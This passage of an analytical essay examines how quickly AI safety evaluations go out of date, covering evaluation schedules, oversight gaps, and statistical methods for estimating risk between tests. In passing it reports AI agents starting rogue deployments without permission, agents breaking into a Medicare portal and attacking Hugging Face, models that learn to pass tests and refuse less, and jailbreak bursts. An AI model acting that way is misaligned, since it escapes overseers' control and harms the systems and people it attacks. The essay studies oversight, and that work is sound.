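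The percentages also hold only if a test during the fault would have exposed it. Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial. Anthropic writes that its evaluations did not detect the faults users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

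If a test that falls in a burst has only a chance s of detecting it, the chance of finding the burst drops from d/h to s × d/h. The average estimate then includes only a fraction s of the burst's contribution to the total, so the method becomes biased. The chance s is zero for a test with no questions that elicit sycophancy.

Whether a test can detect a fault also depends on where the developer runs it. A hundred independent requests to the live Sonnet 4 service in mid-August had a 55% chance of including at least one that went to the wrong server. None would have been misrouted if sent to a separate copy of the model, because the fault was in the live service's routing. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems for this reason.

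### Slow drift

Other changes build up over months, as a model gains users and people find new uses for it. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. This raised the harm that a sycophantic model could do, but OpenAI's safety tests for launches still dealt mostly with malicious users. As uses change, an old set of test questions becomes less representative of them, even if the model stays the same.

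Better scaffolding can have a similar effect. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and retry after a mistake. Outside developers can keep improving it after the safety tests, so a model may be able to complete tasks it failed at launch, even if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) haven't changed.

A developer can see some of this drift in its logs. Suppose that traffic and the chance of harm per session both rise linearly to twice their starting values over the 26 weeks after a test. The expected number of harmful sessions is then 2.33 times what it would have been if neither had changed, so an estimate that assumes no change is 57% too low. Combining the logged traffic with the old failure rate gives 1.5 times the no-change figure, which is still 36% too low, because the logs record the number of sessions but not the rise in risk per session.

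### Models that learn from their users

In all these cases the weights stay fixed between updates, so a developer can at least test the version that people are using. A model that learned from its users would have no fixed version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights whenever people accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

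An assistant that keeps updating its weights after deployment might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn to refuse less. Many users who argue with a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from their satisfaction would gradually give way more often, even if nobody attacked it. The updates change the same weights that store what it learned about refusing harmful requests. By contrast, a user's name remembered from an earlier chat is stored outside the weights, and the developer can delete it.

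Constant testing would only partly help, because a model that learned from the tests might learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from the tested version, retesting it automatically when it reaches that limit, and logging what it has learned. It also suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusal, though it accepts that researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking them as a model learns.

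If each conversation changes the model a little, how outdated a test result is depends on both the number of conversations and the number of weeks since the test. An assistant whose traffic doubled would diverge from the tested version about twice as fast. This problem is still hypothetical for the most capable models. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that this kind of learning had not arrived at scale.

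### An agent scored every fortnight

Incident reports record when conspicuous faults occurred, but not the ordinary variation between them. In a preliminary working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) measured this variation in Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by video. The recruitment firm micro1 uses Zara for roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week.

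Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews from March to August 2026. The recordings came in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. Reviewers checked nine areas, including delays, interruptions, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into a stability index, which they measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores across recordings. Reviewers also marked critical failures, such as lost data or sound badly out of sync with the video.

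The first difficulty was that the reviewers scored differently. Reviewer A scored at least part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 SD lower than A's. B was much stricter about delays, where a reviewer has to judge how long is too long, but the two nearly agreed about whether the video had frozen. But B was more lenient about critical failures, marking them in 2.0% of recordings against A's 5.0%, so no single correction for strictness would have worked.

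Zhang and Esposito treat each score as the agent's true level at the time, plus the reviewer's usual leniency, plus chance. The average score of a batch is then

batch average = true level + Σ (share of the batch scored by each reviewer × that reviewer's leniency) + chance

On 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 SD. The agent had improved by 0.48 SD since 9 May, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13 SD. Over the whole study, raw scores rose by 0.002 SD a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, while adjusted scores rose by 0.102 SD a month.

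The adjustment works because A scored recordings in every batch, so changes over time can be measured on A's scale alone. That gives a similar trend, 0.124 SD a month. The gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across the nine batches they shared, but it showed no trend. If both reviewers had become more lenient, the data would look the same as if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito note that using an AI model as a grader causes the same problem. A developer that replaces its automated grader between two safety tests would need both versions to grade some of the same answers.

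Support requests provide a rough independent check. From May to September, the ratio of interview-related tickets to tickets about technical issues fell by about 10% a month, and the ratio of interview-related tickets to the estimated number of interviews fell by 7% a month. The number of interview-related tickets did not fall, and people who experience a failure don't always complain, so this supports only the direction of the improvement.

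The rate of critical failures moved differently from the index. After adjustment and smoothing, it rose from 2.8% at the end of March to 6.3% around 9 May, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August. Exact tests at the start and end of these 19 weeks would have shown almost no change, and a straight line between them averages 2.65%. If the rate rose steadily to its peak and then fell steadily, its true average was about 4.4%, so the straight-line estimate would be 40% too low.

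The rise in critical failures came around an update on 12 April, when the index improved by 0.20 SD. A safety team that followed only the agent's average quality would have thought the agent was improving. The size of the rise is uncertain because most critical failures were cases of sound out of sync with the picture, and a fault in the recording system may have caused some of them.

Reviewers also noticed something that the checklist missed. For a test version that never reached candidates, their average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while most checklist scores barely changed. OpenAI's expert testers had a similar reaction to GPT-4o when its formal test results looked good.

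### How quickly the results went out of date

Zhang and Esposito estimated how much the agent's true level moved in a typical week. They repeated the estimate excluding the movement across the firm's three logged updates, and again excluding a sudden improvement in late May. The table gives the standard deviation of weekly movement, with 95% intervals.

| Movement included | Stability index (SD) | Critical failures (percentage points) |
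|---|---|---|
| All | 0.075 (0.041–0.142) | 0.93 (0.26–2.11) |
| Without the three logged updates | 0.086 (0.041–0.180) | 0.76 (0.19–2.02) |
| Without the late-May jump either | 0.000 (0–0.151) | 0.67 (0–2.39) |

Removing the logged updates hardly changed the estimate for the index. The index's largest single shift, about 0.34 SD, came between 21 May and 1 June, around seven weeks after the last logged update. The firm may have changed a setting without recording it, or the supplier of the underlying model may have altered it without renaming it. The mix of candidates may also have changed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and later in the summer fewer applicants came through referrals. The data can't separate these explanations, so an unknown part of the movement may have come from the candidates.

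To work out how long a test result stays useful, Zhang and Esposito let uncertainty grow after the last batch:

variance after h weeks = variance at the last batch + q × h

Here q is the variance of a week's movement without the logged updates, 0.086² or about 0.0074. The variance at the last batch was about 0.003. After about five weeks the total reaches 0.04, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.20 SD, the size of the change around the April update. By then the firm could no longer tell whether an equally large change had happened since its last test. The 95% interval for this horizon runs from 1 to 21 weeks, and even its upper end is shorter than six months. At 26 weeks, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 0.44 SD, not far below the entire improvement of 0.53 SD over the study. (Zhang and Esposito also derive a formula for the cheapest interval between tests, but they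 lacked the costs needed to apply it.)

The interval understates the horizon's uncertainty, because the formula assumes many small movements and the index moved in a few steps. With the late-May jump excluded, the data are consistent with no movement between updates, in which case a test result would stay valid until the next update. The horizon therefore depends on how often such jumps happen, and only one occurred in the 19 weeks studied. If jumps occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months is 74%, but because the rate is estimated from a single event, the 95% interval for that chance runs from 3% to almost 100%.

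The study covers one agent at one firm for less than five months, and it measures reliability, not catastrophic risk. An agent with a better-documented setup or a steadier group of users might change less. Severe harms would also be much harder to track than bad interviews. Even if reviewers had found no cases of a rare failure in all 2,611 recordings, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 870 at 95% confidence, which would mean almost 70 failures a week across 60,000 weekly interviews.

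## What periods do current AI safety evaluations cover?

Zhang and Esposito estimated that a test of their interview agent stayed useful for about five weeks. The main public risk assessments of the most capable AI models come out months apart. Between assessments, developers test new models before releasing them, but those tests may not cover the models their own staff are already using.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

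Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report assesses Anthropic's models and safeguards together as they stood on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic may add more recent information, but it claims the report is complete only up to the coverage date.

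A Risk Report has to cover every model that the public can use on that date. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that the model's risks significantly exceed those in an earlier Risk Report. These risks are sabotage by a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) and the automation of AI research. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

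Anthropic also promises to analyse, between Risk Reports, any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the models already analysed, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion.

These rules allow a gap of seven months between coverage dates. For example, Anthropic could publish one Risk Report on 1 January with a coverage date of 2 December, and the next on 1 July with a coverage date of 1 July. On 30 June, the coverage date of the latest complete assessment would be almost seven months old.

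The July report would partly make up for the gap. In it, Anthropic must discuss any notable changes in its safeguards since the last Risk Report, including temporary ones, and review its decisions to start using high-risk models internally. Readers would then learn more about the total risk since December, but too late to influence those decisions.

### From compute to the calendar

Under an earlier version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic had to do a full assessment whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had quadrupled, or after six months of improvements made after training. The original policy, from September 2023, set the time limit at three months. Version 3.4 of the policy has no compute trigger.

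A compute trigger makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up, while a six-month calendar interval does not change. In the current policy's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold and quadruples in about 7.6 months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and quadruple in 3.8 months, so the tests would come twice as often.

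Anthropic lengthened the three-month limit because it found that teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, but says the extra days produced higher-quality results. It wanted to avoid rushing elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test.

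The original policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed a test should still need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, which left a further margin of 1.5 times, or about 2.2 months if effective compute grows ninefold a year. The calculation was sensible, but Anthropic couldn't show that its tests provided the buffer. It had not designed the tests in one domain to do so, and it concedes that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. The October 2024 version called only for informal estimates.

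### Other developers, METR and the law

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also set numerical testing intervals at first. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for a test whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

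Both companies later adopted looser wording. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned to test its most powerful models "regularly". Each test has an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. At that level, the model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 version lists events instead of dates, including the external release of a frontier model, an agent that substantially advances the state of the art (even if only staff use it), and a significant change in how people can use an existing model. An event-based rule can respond quickly to a change that somebody notices, but slow drift may never trigger it.

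METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried assessing whole companies over a fixed period. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how staff used them. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

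METR published these findings on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, so applying the March assessment to those months would contradict its forecast. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July, both after the assessment period.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the next period began in mid-December, it would start nine months after the first ended. As of 23 November, METR's *Updates* page listed no second round, but this is weak evidence because the page doesn't list the first one either.

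Legal deadlines are similar in length to the voluntary ones. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the European Commission's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but this deadline doesn't require them to test for failures they don't yet know about.

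| Scheme | When an assessment is due | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Every 3–6 months | Public models and some internal ones, as of a date up to 30 days before publication |
| Anthropic, analyses between Risk Reports | On release of a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one is significantly riskier | One model |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | "Regularly", with alert thresholds | Its most powerful models |
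| OpenAI (April 2025) | On external release, or after a substantial advance or change in use | The model or agent concerned |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Once so far, with a repeat tentatively planned for late 2026 | Agents used inside four companies from 16 February to 16 March 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Updates at least every 6 months, with exceptions | A signatory's most capable models on the EU market |
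| California, SB 53 | On release, and every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | Released models, and summaries of any assessments of internal use |

### Internal use before release

A company can use a model for months before the public does. Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (August 2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes the systems it covers as "July 15th models", so the coverage date was probably 15 July. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's internal models advanced beyond those in the report.

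In a separate investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR learned of unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. If Model 2 is the same system in both documents, Models 3 and 4 finished training after the coverage date.

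The newer models seem to have been much more capable. Employees using the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But even if the real gain was much smaller, an assessment of Mythos 5 and Model 2 no longer covered the models Anthropic's staff were using.

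METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. The assessment filled part of the gap, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR.

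On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed a change in its position through an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share offering. The amendment, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), states that the company has met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The safety document for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that Anthropic believes this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the safety document assesses a single model while the amendment concerns where the research is heading.

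Public models were better covered during these months, since METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 had its own safety document. For internal models, the 30-day limit starts only when Anthropic decides that a model's risks are significantly greater than before. If the company takes two months to decide, it can publish three months after staff began using the model and still meet the deadline. SB 53 allows similar delays, because it requires summaries of any assessments a developer makes of internal use but sets no date by which each model must have one.

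A later publication date doesn't always mean more recent coverage, either. On 20 October, METR published another review of the August Risk Report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review gave a second opinion about July and added no new observations from October.

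### How large a buffer is needed

An alert threshold has to be low enough that a model just below it can't reach the dangerous level before the next test. The right setting depends on the growth between tests. If a quantity doubles every d months, then over an interval of h months it grows by a factor of

g = 2^(h/d)

and the alert threshold can be at most 1/g of the dangerous level. For a quantity that doubles every four months and a developer that tests every six, g is 2^1.5, or 2.8, so the alert has to sit at 35% of the dangerous level. A developer that set it at 50% could test a model at 49%, see no alert, and find six months later that the model had reached 139%.

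Growth also affects the estimated total. Adding up the quantity over the interval and comparing the result with the first reading carried forward gives

share captured = ln(g) / (g − 1)

For g = 2.8, the estimate captures 57% of the six-month total. Once the next reading is available, linear interpolation between the two readings overestimates the total by only 9%.

| Months since the last assessment | Growth | Share of the total captured by carrying forward | Highest safe alert threshold |
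|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7-fold | 76% | 59% |
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 57% | 35% |
| 7 | 3.4-fold | 51% | 30% |
| 9 | 4.8-fold | 42% | 21% |

Anthropic's rules allow a gap of at most seven months between coverage dates. The gap between METR's two assessment periods would be nine months if the second began in mid-December.

Even these thresholds can leave almost no time to respond. With six-monthly tests and an alert at 35%, the first reading to set off the alert could be anywhere from 35% to just under 100% of the dangerous level, leaving the developer between six months and almost no time to act. If new safeguards take two months to build, the buffer has to cover eight months of growth, which puts the alert at 25%. If the test can also miss a third of what a model can do, the alert has to drop to about 17%. This error may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant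 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

With a low threshold, a developer may have to pay for safeguards or hold a model back long before the model is dangerous, so developers have an incentive to assume slow growth. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the growth rate in the example rose by the same factor, the quantity would grow 7.2-fold in six months instead of 2.8-fold. A model just below the 35% threshold would then reach the dangerous level in a little over three months, about halfway to the next test, so the threshold would have to be lowered to 14% to be safe.

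The formula also assumes smooth growth, and a large enough jump would exceed any buffer based on past growth. When Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer in 2024, it considered the danger minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation of the misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

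All of these figures describe measured capability, and risk can grow faster or slower. Better safeguards might keep the rate of serious failures constant while the length of tasks a model can handle doubles. A small capability gain could also let a model complete the last step of an attack, which would raise the risk much more than the test score. METR's conclusions about the July models illustrate the difference between capability and risk. It thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, but it agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The 57% therefore doesn't measure the share of harm that a developer has counted.

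### Periodic reports or tests at each release

Anthropic favors periodic reports mostly because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than the safety documents for individual releases and to stay applicable for several months. It introduced the coverage date so that its staff wouldn't have to make last-minute changes. This is a reasonable trade if the analysis does stay applicable. But if new internal models finish training every month or two, as they did in autumn 2026, some of the analysis will be out of date soon after publication.

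A stronger argument for periodic assessment, from METR, is that public release is the wrong time to assess some risks. An agent could sabotage research inside the company before any customer has used it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Assessing a company can also cover how its models, monitoring and staff work together, which a test of a single model leaves out.

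This argument supports assessing companies but doesn't settle how often to do it. When a new public model brings a sudden change, a release test will still catch it sooner than a report due in four months. Anthropic's rules combine release tests with scheduled reports, and their weak point is that the company itself judges when a model is "significantly" more capable or risky. A stricter rule could set a deadline that runs from the first day of internal use.

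Developers can also change voluntary schedules. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It publishes each change, and some changes, such as the requirement to disclose redactions, made the rules stricter. Still, an outsider can't be sure that the next Risk Report will follow the timetable in force when the last one appeared.

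METR's company assessments also depend on goodwill. Any of the four companies could have left the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR acknowledges that it designed the process partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. A company whose risk had risen sharply would have had the most reason to leave, and its departure would have made the published average look too good.

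### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, Anthropic wrote that these evaluators could watch models develop during training and follow decisions about how to build and deploy them. That would let them see a model before its first internal use, which neither release tests nor half-yearly reports guarantee.

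Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This is a clear improvement on the October review of the August Risk Report, because Anthropic had the right to veto that review, though it did not do so. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may object publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. Customer data, legal advice and model architecture are normally off limits.

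McCandlish describes METR's assessment of 5 November as separate work that began well before this arrangement, so it doesn't show what the embedded team can do. The arrangement also has no published timetable. In September Anthropic wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Continuous access could turn snapshots into a nearly continuous record, but only if the team measures the same things regularly. If the team publishes twice a year, people outside the company will still get only two measurements a year.

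Amodei now wants the law to require such access. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators, risk assessments and limits on the pace of progress. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. The first assessment would then come before any internal use, though the model could still change afterwards.

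Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Slower progress reduces the buffer needed, just as more frequent tests do. If the quantity in the example doubled every six months instead of every four, a developer that tested every six months could set its alert at 50% of the dangerous level instead of 35%. But a single delay of six weeks or more doesn't change the doubling time by itself, and Anthropic's staff can keep using and improving its existing models.

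## How can a period's total risk be estimated from a few evaluations?

A developer that tests a model every few months also has records from between the tests, such as the date of each update and the number of sessions each day. It can use these records to split the period into pieces in which the risk was roughly steady, estimate the risk in each piece and add the results.

### Adding up the pieces

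A new piece starts at every dated change, such as a new model version, a new system prompt, the appearance of a jailbreak or a patch. Each piece k has its own chance of a serious failure per session, pₖ, and its own number of logged sessions, Nₖ. The expected number of failures is

H = Σ pₖ × Nₖ

The table applies this to an invented half-year.

| Piece | Weeks | Sessions (millions) | Failures per million sessions | Failures |
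|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| New version | 6 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| New version, jailbreak in circulation | 2 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| New version, patched | 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Half-year | 26 | 40 | | 105 |

Applying the first evaluation's failure rate to all 40 million sessions would give 80 failures. Averaging the four failure rates would give 6 per million, or 240 failures in total, because the two weeks of the jailbreak would count as much as the ten weeks after the patch.

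Some pieces of the period will have no test of their own. Unlike a hydrologist, who can't go back to sample a river as it was in March, a developer can still test the March version of its model in June if it kept that version, its instructions and a sample of March's conversations.

The method only handles changes that somebody recorded. For the interview agent that Zhang and Esposito studied, the largest shift in quality came weeks after the last logged update. The method also needs an interpolation rule within each piece, usually the assumption that the failure rate was constant.

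### When exposure and the failure rate move together

Multiplying the average number of sessions by the average failure rate gives an accurate estimate only if the two are unrelated. Suppose a model has 2 million sessions in its first month, with 1 failure per million, and 6 million in its second, with 5 failures per million. The true total is 2 + 30 = 32 failures. The averages are 4 million sessions a month and 3 failures per million, which give 12 failures a month, or 24 over the two months.

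The missing 8 failures come from the covariance between sessions per month (u) and failures per session (p):

average of (u × p) = (average u × average p) + cov(u, p)

Both quantities are 2 below their averages in the first month and 2 above in the second. The product of the deviations is 4 each time, so the covariance is 4 failures a month. If the busy month had been the safer one, the true total would have been 10 + 6 = 16 failures, and the shortcut would have been 8 too high.

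Estimating each month separately removes this error, but it can recur within a month, for example if a safety check switches off at the busiest hours. Sampling sessions at random, instead of moments in time, avoids the error, as flow-weighting does for rivers. In the example, three quarters of the sampled sessions would come from the second month. The average failure rate in the sample would be (¼ × 1) + (¾ × 5) = 4 per million, which gives the correct total of 32 failures over 8 million sessions.

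### What a clean test leaves open

Many safety tests find no failures at all, and entering a zero in the sum would be a mistake. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly exp(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≤ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million sessions. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once per million sessions, a developer would need about 3 million clean trials.

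The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial than to 300. If the grader catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Randomly sampling real sessions gives a version of the bound that holds even if the risk came in bursts. Suppose a developer checks one random session in every 1,000 throughout the year and finds no failures. If there had been 3,000 failures, the chance of missing them all would have been 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that there were no more than about 3,000 failures that year.

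### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Running three million trials for every piece would be too expensive for most tests. Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by replacing the yes-or-no result with a probability. A model may refuse a request a hundred times in a row and still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful reply, and these small probabilities show how close the model is to failing.

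The forecast relies on a pattern among the riskiest requests. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1-in-10⁶ chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1-in-10⁴ chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between one request in 100 and one in 1,000. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold step, it is 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. A deployment of 100,000 requests should then include one with about a 1-in-60 chance of a harmful reply, far higher than any in the test.

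Jones and colleagues give each request a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and write S(ψ) for the share of requests that score higher than ψ. They assume that in the extreme tail

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n requests. To forecast a total, they draw n probabilities at random, taking the ordinary ones from the test results and the extreme ones from the line.

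They tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how likely the riskiest of 90,000 was to get a harmful reply, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the results. When they used tests of 1,000 requests to forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply, the typical error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

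These were favourable conditions. A language model wrote all the requests from the same instructions, so the test and the simulated deployment had the same mix of requests, and nobody adjusted a request after seeing it fail. In most of the experiments, "harmful" meant producing one specific sentence, whose probability the team could calculate directly.

The method did worse in a later test on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose to illustrate a large error. An offensive first word is very different from a catastrophe, but eleven errors in the same direction suggest that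 real prompts can violate the method's assumptions.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two such assumptions: the tail stays straight well beyond the test data, and the test includes the kinds of request that turn out to be riskiest. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a new jailbreak. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none, so the line would describe only the other requests, while a million sessions would include about 100 uses of the jailbreak. They also prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously at the extreme. A change in users too small to notice could therefore make the forecast badly wrong, so each piece of the period needs its own forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would make it less vulnerable to such changes.

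Other methods deliberately make rare failures more common, then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues steer a model toward harmful replies and give each one less weight in proportion to how much more likely the steering made it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work in stages. They find the prompts that produce, say, the longest 10% of replies, search among similar prompts for the longest 10% of those, and multiply the probabilities. With as few as 200 prompts, they could estimate how often a model produced extremely long replies. But they generate their prompts from random numbers, not from users, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. A developer can use such figures to compare models, but can't multiply them by the number of logged sessions to estimate a period's total risk.

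### Allowing for bursts that no test found

Even an exact failure rate for every tested week leaves out bursts that happen between tests. The developer in the running example can account for them by estimating the probability of a burst before testing begins, then updating that estimate with the test results.

Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 50% chance that a year contains one two-week burst of 50 failures a week. Four quarterly tests all show 1 failure a week. If there was a burst, the chance that all four tests missed it was 11/13, and if there was none, quiet results were certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a burst is now

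(0.5 × 11/13) / (0.5 × 11/13 + 0.5 × 1) = 11/24, or 46%

Four accurate tests have lowered the probability of a burst only from 50% to 46%. A burst would have added 98 failures to the usual 52, so the expected total is 52 + 0.46 × 98 = 97. This figure averages a 54% chance of a year with about 52 failures and a 46% chance of a year with about 150, so the actual total is unlikely to be close to 97.

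The result depends heavily on what the developer assumes a burst would look like. The table gives the year's expected total after four quiet tests, if the chance of a burst was put at 50% before testing.

| Length of burst | Probability after four quiet tests | 10 failures a week in burst | 50 a week | 500 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 48% | 56 | 76 | 292 |
| 2 weeks | 46% | 60 | 97 | 509 |
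| 6 weeks | 35% | 71 | 155 | 1,100 |
| 12 weeks | 7% | 60 | 94 | 480 |

Tests 13 weeks apart that find no burst are good evidence against a 12-week burst, because they would almost certainly have caught one. They are very weak evidence about whether a short burst occurred, and they don't show how high the risk rose during a burst they missed. The estimate depends just as much on the probability of a burst assumed before testing. For a two-week burst of 50 a week, the expected total is 60 if that probability is 10% and 139 if it is 90%.

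A developer can base these assumptions on its own past incidents, but that record is likely to lack the bursts nobody noticed, so it makes sense to calculate the total risk for several plausible bursts. If the decision depends on which burst is assumed, the developer needs better evidence about bursts more than it needs another accurate test.

### Pairing a rough monitor with careful measurements

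A crude signal that covers the whole year can provide that evidence. Suppose user complaints rise noticeably in 80% of bursts and never at other times. If complaints stay flat all year, the probability of a burst falls from 46% to 14%, and the expected total falls from 97 to 66 failures. The complaints don't measure the failure rate, but they give the developer more evidence about bursts than the four tests did.

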